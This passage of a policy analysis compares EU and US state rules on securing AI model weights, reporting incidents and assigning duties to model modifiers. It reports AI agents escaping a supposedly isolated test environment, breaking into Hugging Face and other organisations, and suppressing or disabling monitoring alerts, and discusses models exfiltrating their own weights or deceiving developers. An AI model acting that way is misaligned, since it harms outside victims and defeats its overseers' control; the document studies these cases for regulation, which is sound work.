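The research organisation RAND (2024) explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* that weights are an attractive target because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model, including the data, the research and the computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief could generate about 750,000 words for under $5. The thief would also need to know the model's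 architecture, but that is harder to keep secret and might be apparent from the weights.

Theft of a model's weights can undo much of what the other duties achieve. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds that it could help someone build a weapon, and judges the risk acceptable because its filters block such requests. That judgement holds only while the developer controls every copy of the model.

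Training methods are worth stealing too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar analysis to these methods, which are spread across source code, documents and the memories of staff. An employee can give one away in a short conversation. A thief who learns a method still has to pay for training, whereas stolen weights are ready to use. Weights are easier to guard, because they take up terabytes and few people need to copy them.

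### RAND's five security levels

RAND drew on interviews with about 30 experts to define five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. It then defined a security level (SL) for each class and listed the measures a system at that level would probably need. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
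|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who pick targets at random | Standard commercial security products, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Tightly restricted access to weights, two independent layers of security |
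| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, specialised hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

To move from SL2 to SL3, the company has to start treating its own staff as a possible threat. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, which isn't designed to stop them.

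The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a company must let no more than a few dozen people access the weights. The higher levels are therefore informed estimates, and a company that adopted every SL4 measure could still lose its weights to a state.

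RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. In May 2026 another group released the first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for AI data centres. The standard gives developers a target, but meeting it might require them to redesign their data centres.

### Europe's security goal

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice adds detail to this duty by requiring signatories to write down a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of attacker they intend to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the provider expects, given the model's current and probable future capabilities.

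The Code then lists measures to meet the goal. Their main purposes are to:

- **control access**, by recording every device that stores the weights and reviewing at least every six months who may use them
- **make copies useless to a thief**, by encrypting the weights in storage and in transit
- **reduce the risk from insiders**, through background checks and training
- **contain the model itself**, in case it tries to copy its own weights out or sabotage the company's work
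- **check that the defences work**, through simulated attacks, rewards for people who report flaws and, where the company lacks expertise, outside security reviews

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that serves the same purpose, but must justify the change in its report to the AI Office. The signatory can also phase in the measures as the model becomes more capable, since a half-trained model with limited capabilities doesn't need as much protection as the finished one.

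The Security Goal most resembles SL3, since both cover insiders and capable criminals. The Code also includes some measures that RAND reserves for SL4, such as periodic tests of employees' integrity and, where appropriate, hardware that protects the weights while the model is running. But it omits SL3's two independent layers of security, so a provider could follow the Code and still fall short of SL3.

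The Code's drafters may have considered a fixed minimum level of security. METR's template for safety frameworks required security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". METR based an early version of the template on the third draft of the Code and later revised it to follow the final text (METR, 2025). The final Code cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance with which a provider can compare its measures.

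Leaving out a number gives providers more freedom, but it doesn't necessarily let them ignore state attackers. A company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that no foreign intelligence service wants to steal it. If the company expects such an attack, its Security Goal must cover state attackers, and SL3 would no longer be enough.

The duty to secure a model can also conflict with the duty to test it. Evaluators need access to a version of the model with few safeguards, and every extra person with that access is another possible source of a leak. The Code tells signatories to weigh this risk, but a company could use it as an excuse to give evaluators less access than they need. The AI Office would then have to judge whether the company's concern was genuine.

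### Describing security in the states

California and New York require a large frontier developer's safety framework to cover, in Gluck's summary, "cybersecurity practices and how they secure unreleased model weights". Illinois will have a similar rule from 2028. The attorney general has more to enforce if the developer makes a specific promise, such as requiring two employees to approve any copying of the weights, than if it makes a vague one, such as "industry-standard protections". Developers may also redact the details to protect cybersecurity, which leaves the public unable to judge how good the defences are.

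The phrase "unreleased model weights" could mean the weights of models that haven't been released yet, or any weights that the company hasn't released. The second reading makes more sense. A company that sells online access to a model has released the model but not its weights, so under the first reading the framework could leave out the company's best-selling product. A thief would want the weights of a model on sale at least as much as those of a model still in training.

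The California and New York laws require developers to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to Gluck.

People generally agree that developers should protect their models, but they disagree about whether to set a security standard. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and other frameworks and found security measures in all but one. The exception was Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a transparency law, and CSIS called the omission surprising.

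One argument against a security standard is that companies already have a strong reason to protect an asset that cost them tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a $1 million penalty adds little to it. But the company's loss doesn't include the harm a thief could do to other people. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, add that competition can push companies to underinvest in security, because it slows development and each company may expect its rivals to spend less on it. They doubt that market incentives are enough, particularly against theft by states.

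### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic and Google both strengthened their protections in 2025 as their models became more capable. In May, Anthropic activated protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 because it couldn't rule out that its latest Claude model might help someone develop biological weapons. Google adopted stronger security after finding that a version of Gemini was getting close to being able to help users carry out damaging cyberattacks, Mitch and colleagues report.

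Anthropic's Level 3 is part of the company's own scale, which covers misuse as well as theft, so it is not the same as RAND's SL3. Comparing companies is generally difficult. Mitch and colleagues cite a review of frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Those frameworks drew on various standards, including US government guidance, an accounting body's audit criteria and RAND's report. Companies also differed on when a model needs more security and what to add then.

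OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model over security in 2026. The company says it has isolated its frontier research more thoroughly, expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing, and clarified its rules on when staff must raise concerns.

These statements describe security measures, but RAND's levels are defined by which attackers a company can withstand. A company can add a hundred controls and still have a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine. Someone with a crime syndicate's skills would have to attack the company to find out whether it could withstand one, and the company would have good reason not to publish the details of what they found.

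### A fixed cost that weighs more on small firms

Much of the cost of security doesn't depend on a company's size. RAND's SL2 calls for qualified security staff to be available at all times. If that means one person on duty every hour of the week, the company needs at least five people working 40 hours each. Five people are 0.1% of the workforce at a company with 5,000 employees, but more than 40% at a company with twelve.

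Some security costs are lower for smaller companies. A small company has fewer employees to screen and fewer who need access to the weights. It can also hire a contractor to monitor its network and rely on a cloud provider for physical security. These savings matter most at the lower security levels. RAND found that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, and at SL4 a company may have to change how its data centres are built.

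Mitch and colleagues found evidence of this problem in defence contracting, where the US government requires suppliers to protect sensitive information. Many small businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, say these rules are a significant barrier to entry, and some have given up on defence work. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a typical small contractor doesn't have tens of millions of dollars to spend on a single project. A start-up that can afford a training run above 10^26 operations can probably afford five security staff, though perhaps not SL4 security.

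A start-up with $60 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has no security duty under the American state laws, because they require a safety framework only from large frontier developers. If it signs the European Code, it must meet the Code's full security commitment. Small signatories may put less detail in their reports to the AI Office, but neither the security commitment nor the list of measures is reduced for them.

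The European approach is harder on small companies but fits the risk better. Weights stolen from a twelve-person company are just as dangerous as those stolen from a large one, and a thief who can choose will target the company with weaker defences. Relief based on revenue lowers a small company's costs but makes its weights easier to steal.

Governments could instead share the cost. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers access to government programmes that vet staff and test defences with simulated attacks. US agencies already provide such tests to defence contractors for free. In one example scheme from Mitch and colleagues, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to defend it against attacks by states, whatever the developer's revenue. Government experts would test the defences, and fines would be capped at a percentage of revenue. This would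 ease the burden without lowering the standard, although the developer would still have to pay to fix any weaknesses the testers found.

### When the weights are public

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, after which protecting them from theft serves no purpose. The Code therefore ends the security duty once the weights are public, or once the developer has securely deleted them. Until then, the developer must protect them like any others, because a thief could use the model before the developer has finished assessing it.

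The provider of an open-weight model still has to assess and reduce the model's risks before release. This can be harder than for a closed model because the provider can't monitor users, close accounts or withdraw the model, and anyone can modify it. Publishing the weights gives everyone what a thief would otherwise have to steal, so the provider must be able to justify the risk without relying on safeguards that only work on its own servers. RAND likewise says that developers should base the decision to publish on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

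The Code also exempts a closed model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model with public weights. Suppose a small company has a closed model that can find simple software flaws, and a larger company publishes the weights of a better one. A criminal then has little reason to steal the small company's model, and the Code no longer requires the small company to protect it. The small company will probably still want to, for commercial reasons.

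This exemption could help small developers more than any rule based on size, because it covers those whose models are less capable than the best open-weight models. It also fits the risk, since stealing a weaker model gives an attacker little that isn't already available. But the security commitment doesn't explain how to compare two models. A model could be worse than an open-weight model at almost everything but better at biology, and a provider that compared only average scores might stop protecting it, even though its ability in biology would make it worth stealing.

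The exemption also means that one company's decision to publish a model can end the security duties of many others. That makes sense if publishing it was safe. If it was a mistake, the dangerous ability is already public, and guarding weaker models won't undo that.

### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026, about a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the monitoring it wants during training and testing would cover only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to prevent models from getting around the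 company's internal controls.

SB 53's rule on weights is about preventing theft, while OpenAI's proposal is mainly about containing the model. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model evading human oversight during internal use, but it lets them choose the precautions. The EU's Code is closer to OpenAI's proposal, because it treats the model as a possible insider threat and lists isolated test environments among its measures.

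The proposal could also benefit OpenAI commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company said its own improvements had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, the chief executive who thought the proposal might protect OpenAI from competitors, pointed out that smaller companies may be less able to absorb such costs. Once OpenAI has paid for the improvements, a law that makes its rivals do the same removes its cost disadvantage at no extra expense to OpenAI.

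The harm to small companies would depend on which developers the amendment covered. If it applied only to large frontier developers, as the framework duty does now, a start-up with $60 million in revenue would pay nothing. The cost would fall on OpenAI's biggest rivals, which can afford it, and on companies whose revenue had just passed $500 million. If it covered every frontier developer, the objection would be much stronger.

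OpenAI wants federal rules to exempt start-ups and open-weight models, according to the trade publication Forkast, which nevertheless argues that the plan would protect established companies from competition. A rule that exempts start-ups seems unlikely to keep them out of the market, though it might discourage them from growing past the limit. The exemption is easier to criticise on safety grounds. A start-up's model could break out of a test environment too, and so could an open-weight model before its release, when only its developer can contain it.

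## What must be reported when something goes wrong?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, but California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state laws mostly require a report only after someone has died or been injured. The European rules cover more kinds of harm, and the Code of Practice also covers serious cyberattacks.

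### Critical safety incidents in the states

AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
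4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Property damage alone can be enough only for the second event. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the harm presumably must be on roughly that scale. A model that escaped and did $200 million of damage without injuring anyone would probably not qualify.

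The fourth event, deception by the model, requires no harm, but it doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to bring it out. Without this exception, a company that tested whether its model would lie would have to report every test in which it did. The other three events have no such exception.

According to Gluck, New York uses the same definitions. Gluck's comparison includes "loss of property" in the third event, but the enacted text of SB 53 doesn't. The difference matters because almost any successful hack costs the victim money to clean up, which could count as a loss of property.

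In California, every frontier developer must report these incidents, whatever its revenue. The report only has to give the date, a short, plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and, from January 2027, publish anonymised totals every year.

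### Serious incidents in Europe

The EU's term is "serious incident". As DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act, it means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

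A single death meets the definition, as does serious property damage far below $1 billion. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which industry has widely criticised. The definition also refers to an AI *system*, meaning a product such as a chatbot, but the reporting duty falls on the provider of the *model* inside it.

The Code of Practice makes the duty more concrete. It adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. It also requires signatories to check outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, for incidents and to make it easy for users to report them.

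### Deadlines, and when they start

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours.

The AI Act requires providers to report "without undue delay", in the words of Article 55 quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code turns this into four deadlines for a first report, which run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement:

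| Harm | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Signatories have more time to report a death than a cyberattack. One reason could be that cyberattacks and infrastructure failures can spread while the company investigates, so an early warning lets others protect themselves. Signatories must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

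The date from which a reporting deadline is counted can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose a company's model breaks into a hospital network on 1 March and a patient is injured as a result. By 4 March, the company's logs make the model's involvement likely, and on 20 March an investigation confirms it. The New York report is due on 7 March and the report under the Code on 9 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would give it until 4 April. If discovery means having good reason to believe the incident happened, the deadline is 19 March.

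California and New York also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The emergency rule has a gap because it covers only critical safety incidents, and a loss of control counts as one only after it has caused death or injury, unless it meets another of the definitions. If a developer loses control of a model that is about to shut down a hospital's ventilators, the literal text may not require a warning until a patient is harmed. A responsible company would warn the hospital anyway, and a court might read the rule less strictly, but the legislature could easily fix the wording.

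### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. It had been internally testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and gained unauthorised access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

California's later lawsuit alleges that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said its own customers' data and services were unaffected.

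Neither company reported any deaths or injuries, which rules out the first and third events on California's list. Nothing suggests harm on the scale the second requires.

The fourth is less clear. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but the law also requires that they used deception against the company and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The testing exception might not have applied, because OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack, not whether they would deceive it. Still, escaping from a closed environment isn't necessarily deceptive.

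### Was it because the models were unreleased?

SB 53 already applies to models before their release, though OpenAI's request that California extend it to models in training or evaluation could suggest otherwise. The definition of an incident refers to a "frontier model", whether or not the developer has released it, and the reporting form includes a specific question about internal use. If the same models had injured someone during the same test, OpenAI would have had to report it, provided the models were above the compute threshold.

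SB 53 may leave a smaller gap early in training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model that will use 2 × 10^26 operations in total but has used only 4 × 10^25 so far arguably isn't a frontier model yet, although its developer already counts as a frontier developer.

The compute threshold doesn't explain the July result either, because the incident wouldn't have had to be reported even if every model involved had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold could matter for other companies, such as Anthropic, which disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with such models but doesn't require it.

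The July incident was therefore not reportable because it did not meet the law's requirement of death or injury. Extending the law to earlier stages of training would not have made the incident reportable unless the legislature also changed that requirement.

### How the injury requirement got into the law

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was broader. It would have required developers to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a covered model within 72 hours. These incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Such an event would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The July incident would have had a good chance of qualifying.

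SB 53 also started out broader. In 2025, a press release on the California State Senate's website gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers would have to report. Legislators then narrowed some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature analysis. The explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* reports that the last round of amendments added the condition of "death or bodily injury".

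*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, said after the July incident that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. The texts of the bills support him on reporting. But SB 1047's broader definition came with a duty of reasonable care and liability for catastrophic harms, and California could have adopted the definition without either.

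The injury requirement also fits poorly with the legislature's reasons for wanting reports. SB 53's findings call for telling public authorities promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company is clearly an emerging risk, and a report that waits until the model injures someone comes after the risk has emerged.

### Could a similar incident escape the European rule?

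*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be.

Article 2(8) of the Act is a concern because it excludes research, testing and development of a model before its release, except for testing in real-world conditions. If the next breakout involves only unreleased models, their developer could argue that the Act doesn't apply. The AI Office could reply that a model attacking real companies is operating in real-world conditions. It could also point out that providers must usually notify it of a systemic-risk model before release, so the Act must apply to unreleased models in some respects. But the developer might answer that an accidental escape isn't "testing" of any kind.

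The stage of development is therefore a bigger problem in Europe than in California. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

A provider might also avoid reporting an incident because the harm wasn't severe enough. If a model breaks into a company's systems and reads a few files, that is a serious security breach, but it may not cause "serious harm to property" or violate anyone's fundamental rights. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches would help, but the Code is voluntary. OpenAI has signed it, but a provider that hasn't could rely on the Act's narrower wording.

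OpenAI's other incidents show how much discretion a company has over what it reports. In September, independent security researchers said publicly that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said its agents had used the registry to carry out harmless tasks and retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. It also didn't report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

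Euractiv's headline presents the missing RubyGems report as a breach of EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. OpenAI reported only what appears to be its worst incident, so Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the duty narrowly. That seems plausible, though a narrow reading may also be correct in the forum case.

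Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October the AI Office went beyond informal dialogue and sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reported that the AI Office had found insufficient the documents the two companies volunteered. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. They may show how the AI Office interprets the Act, but only a court can settle whether that interpretation is right.

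### California's investigation and lawsuit

Although SB 53 didn't require a report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. His office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November.

The lawsuit relies on much older laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

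The complaint contains the best evidence so far of what a narrow reporting rule can miss. According to Xinhua, it alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but had disclosed only 27 of them publicly. If this is right, the state learned of at least two-thirds of the cases only by investigating. The complaint is one side's account, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness.

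Another episode in the complaint comes closer to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This sounds like the fourth kind of incident, and the testing exception wouldn't cover ordinary internal use. OpenAI would have had to report it to the state if the agents' behaviour was deceptive and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the Public Records Act.

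Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he sued. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count many more violations if it found that OpenAI had misled large numbers of people. For a company of OpenAI's size, the more serious threats are probably court orders to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

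The lawsuit shows that the state can act without an incident report. But the state began investigating only after OpenAI itself had disclosed the July hack. A company that had kept quiet might have avoided both the investigation and the lawsuit, at least until its victim or a whistleblower came forward.

### OpenAI's proposed definition

The amendment OpenAI requested in August would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, as quoted by Constantin.

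The July incident fits this description, which doesn't require anyone to be injured. The word "could" is fairly broad and might cover a failed attack. But the conduct must threaten both a third party's security controls and its confidential information. The definition would exclude a model that knocked a website offline without reading anything private, or one that sabotaged only its own developer.

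OpenAI used a broader test when deciding whom to warn about its own models. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the company had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by 30 September. It sent notices where models had bypassed security controls, where they might have made an online service less available, and where they had otherwise harmed a website or service. If OpenAI can apply that test voluntarily, California could reasonably use it as a starting point for a legal one.

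OpenAI's request also focuses on monitoring, which is of limited use to the state unless developers must report what they find. No amendment to SB 53's definition of an incident appears to have passed by early December. OpenAI made the request ten days before the end of the legislature's two-year session, and the next session begins on 7 December.

### False alarms and small response teams

A broader definition would produce more reports, many of them about events that turn out not to matter. If every loss of control during testing were reportable and ten large developers each had 80 a year, the Office of Emergency Services would receive about 15 reports a week. Its staff could read that many short reports, but they would need to know a lot about frontier AI to pick out the one that mattered. Singer and colleagues therefore include how to triage incident information among the choices California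 must make, and they also urge the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Defining a broader duty is also difficult. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). AI regulators have even less experience to draw on. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Companies can at least apply California's test quickly, since it requires death or injury.

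Short deadlines are hardest on small companies. If a twelve-person start-up discovers an incident on a Friday evening, its New York report is due on Monday evening. The engineers who understand what happened may spend the weekend trying to contain it, and the company may need to pay an outside lawyer to decide whether the incident must be reported. A large developer can give these jobs to separate teams.

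The reporting deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, so the duty doesn't by itself require a round-the-clock response team. A start-up whose staff were asleep during an incident doesn't lose that time. This makes the duty cheaper to meet, but it also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. A developer with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents than a careful competitor, and so have fewer to report. A duty to monitor would correct this, but it would bring back much of the cost.

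Fear of punishment can also discourage reporting. According to act legal, the European Commission's published template for serious-incident reports states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without such an assurance, a company's lawyers may advise it to interpret "serious" as narrowly as possible, especially now that the number of incidents OpenAI acknowledged to investigators has become part of a lawsuit.

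Allowing a brief, provisional first report would remove much of the conflict between speed and accuracy. SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports, and the Code expects them to add details later. California could require a report of a few sentences within 72 hours whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems, whether or not anyone is injured. Less serious losses of control could go into the confidential summaries that large developers already send the state. A start-up would then have to report quickly only when its model had affected an outsider, who would usually need to be warned just as quickly.

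## Who is responsible when someone else modifies the model?

Many companies that sell AI products modify a model that another developer has published or licensed instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning gives an existing model a little more training, usually on examples of a particular task or style. Further training, also called continued pretraining, does this on a much larger scale to add knowledge or skills. In distillation, a developer trains a second model to imitate the first one's outputs, which doesn't require access to the first model's weights.

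Legislators who require risk assessments and incident reports have to decide who is responsible for them after someone else modifies the model. The original developer can't foresee everything other people will do with the model, while the modifier may know little about its training data or weaknesses. If every modifier had the full duties, a hospital that tuned a large model to write discharge letters would have to assess whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. But if modifiers had no duties, a company could retrain a model almost completely and leave the original developer responsible for the result.

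### Europe's one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't settle who must comply after a modification, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission tried to fill the gap in its July 2025 guidelines. A downstream modifier is someone other than the original provider who isn't acting on the provider's behalf. In the Commission's view, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

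If a base model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider is 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original compute. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^23 FLOP, about 0.3% of the original compute, has no provider duties. A company that trains it further with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the original compute, becomes a provider.

The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a bigger model. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6PD). For ordinary training, a modifier therefore exceeds the one-third threshold by using more than a third as much data as the original developer. If the original developer used 20 trillion tokens, a modifier can add about 6.6 trillion before exceeding it, whatever the size of the model.

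The Commission's first version, put out for consultation in spring 2025, set a much stricter threshold of around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The fine-tune with 10^23 FLOP would have been more than 30 times over that threshold.

Under the final rule, the European Commission expects few modifiers to become providers for now, though it thinks the number may grow. It doesn't appear to have revised the rule since. Its *General FAQ* repeats the one-third figure but presents it as a firm limit, whereas the guidelines call it indicative and allow the Commission to judge each case. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* is closer to the guidelines, treating "significant change" as the core test and the fraction as a rule of thumb. The difference matters when someone makes a dangerous change with very little compute.

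Who controls the weights also matters. A bank that fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service does not hold the weights, so the Commission might decide that the developer, rather than the bank, modified the model. In a 2026 FAQ, the AI Office explains that duties may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

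If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it isn't. This lowers the modifier's threshold by two-thirds for the base model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For a base model of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold falls from 2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, a factor of 60. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask the original developer for the figure, or to estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data.

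### What the new provider must do

If neither the original model nor the modified one is a systemic-risk model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. It must document what it changed, have a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

A modifier who becomes a provider by changing a systemic-risk model has many more duties, because the Commission presumes that the modified model also poses systemic risk. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The guidelines don't limit these duties to the modification. Limiting them would be hard, because a new capability can be dangerous in combination with one the model already had. The original provider keeps its own duties for the original model.

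The new provider may have to assess a model it knows little about. Model providers must normally supply documentation to companies that build on their models, but free and open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt. A company could take such a model past 10^25 FLOP with its own training and have only the information the original developer chose to publish.

A company can become a model's provider without modifying the model. Suppose an American developer clearly excludes the EU when it licenses its model, but a European start-up builds the model into an app and sells the app in the EU anyway. The Commission would treat the start-up as the model's provider. If the model were a systemic-risk model, the start-up would have the full set of duties.

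### Models over the threshold with no responsible provider

A modifier who becomes a provider must count both its own compute and the compute used to produce the weights it started from. This can turn an ordinary model into a systemic-risk model, as in the third row below.

| Original model (FLOP) | Modifier's compute (FLOP) | Share of original | Total (FLOP) | Modifier's position under the one-third rule |
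|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 10^23 | 0.3% | 3.0 × 10^25 | Not a provider |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 50% | 4.5 × 10^25 | Provider of a systemic-risk model |
| 6 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 83% | 1.1 × 10^25 | Provider of a systemic-risk model |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | 1.1 × 10^25 | Not a provider |

In the last row, the model passes 10^25 FLOP but nobody has the heavier duties, because the original developer's version stayed below the threshold and the modifier used less than a third of the original compute. If the original developer had added the same 2 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have had to notify the Commission, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run has begun as part of the same model. The AI Office could still argue that the modifier made a significant change, but the modifier could cite the FAQ in response.

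The guidelines also have no rule for a chain of modifiers. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they received, none of them crosses the line, even though the final model has used more than twice the compute of the original.

### A small addition past 10^26 in the states

California, New York and Illinois have no one-third rule. They define a frontier model by its total training compute, including the compute used for any fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". When one company does all the training, all of that compute clearly counts toward the total.

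In the hard case, one company might train a model with 9.8 × 10^25 operations and publish the weights. Another might then fine-tune it with 4 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10^26. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as covering cumulative compute from initial training and later modifications. By that description, the fine-tuned version is a frontier model.

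However, the duties fall on frontier developers, and California's definition requires that the developer "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" for the model as the threshold specifies. The second company used 4% of that amount, and the first company's own model stopped short of the threshold. Read literally, SB 53 makes neither company a frontier developer, even though the modified model could be a frontier model.

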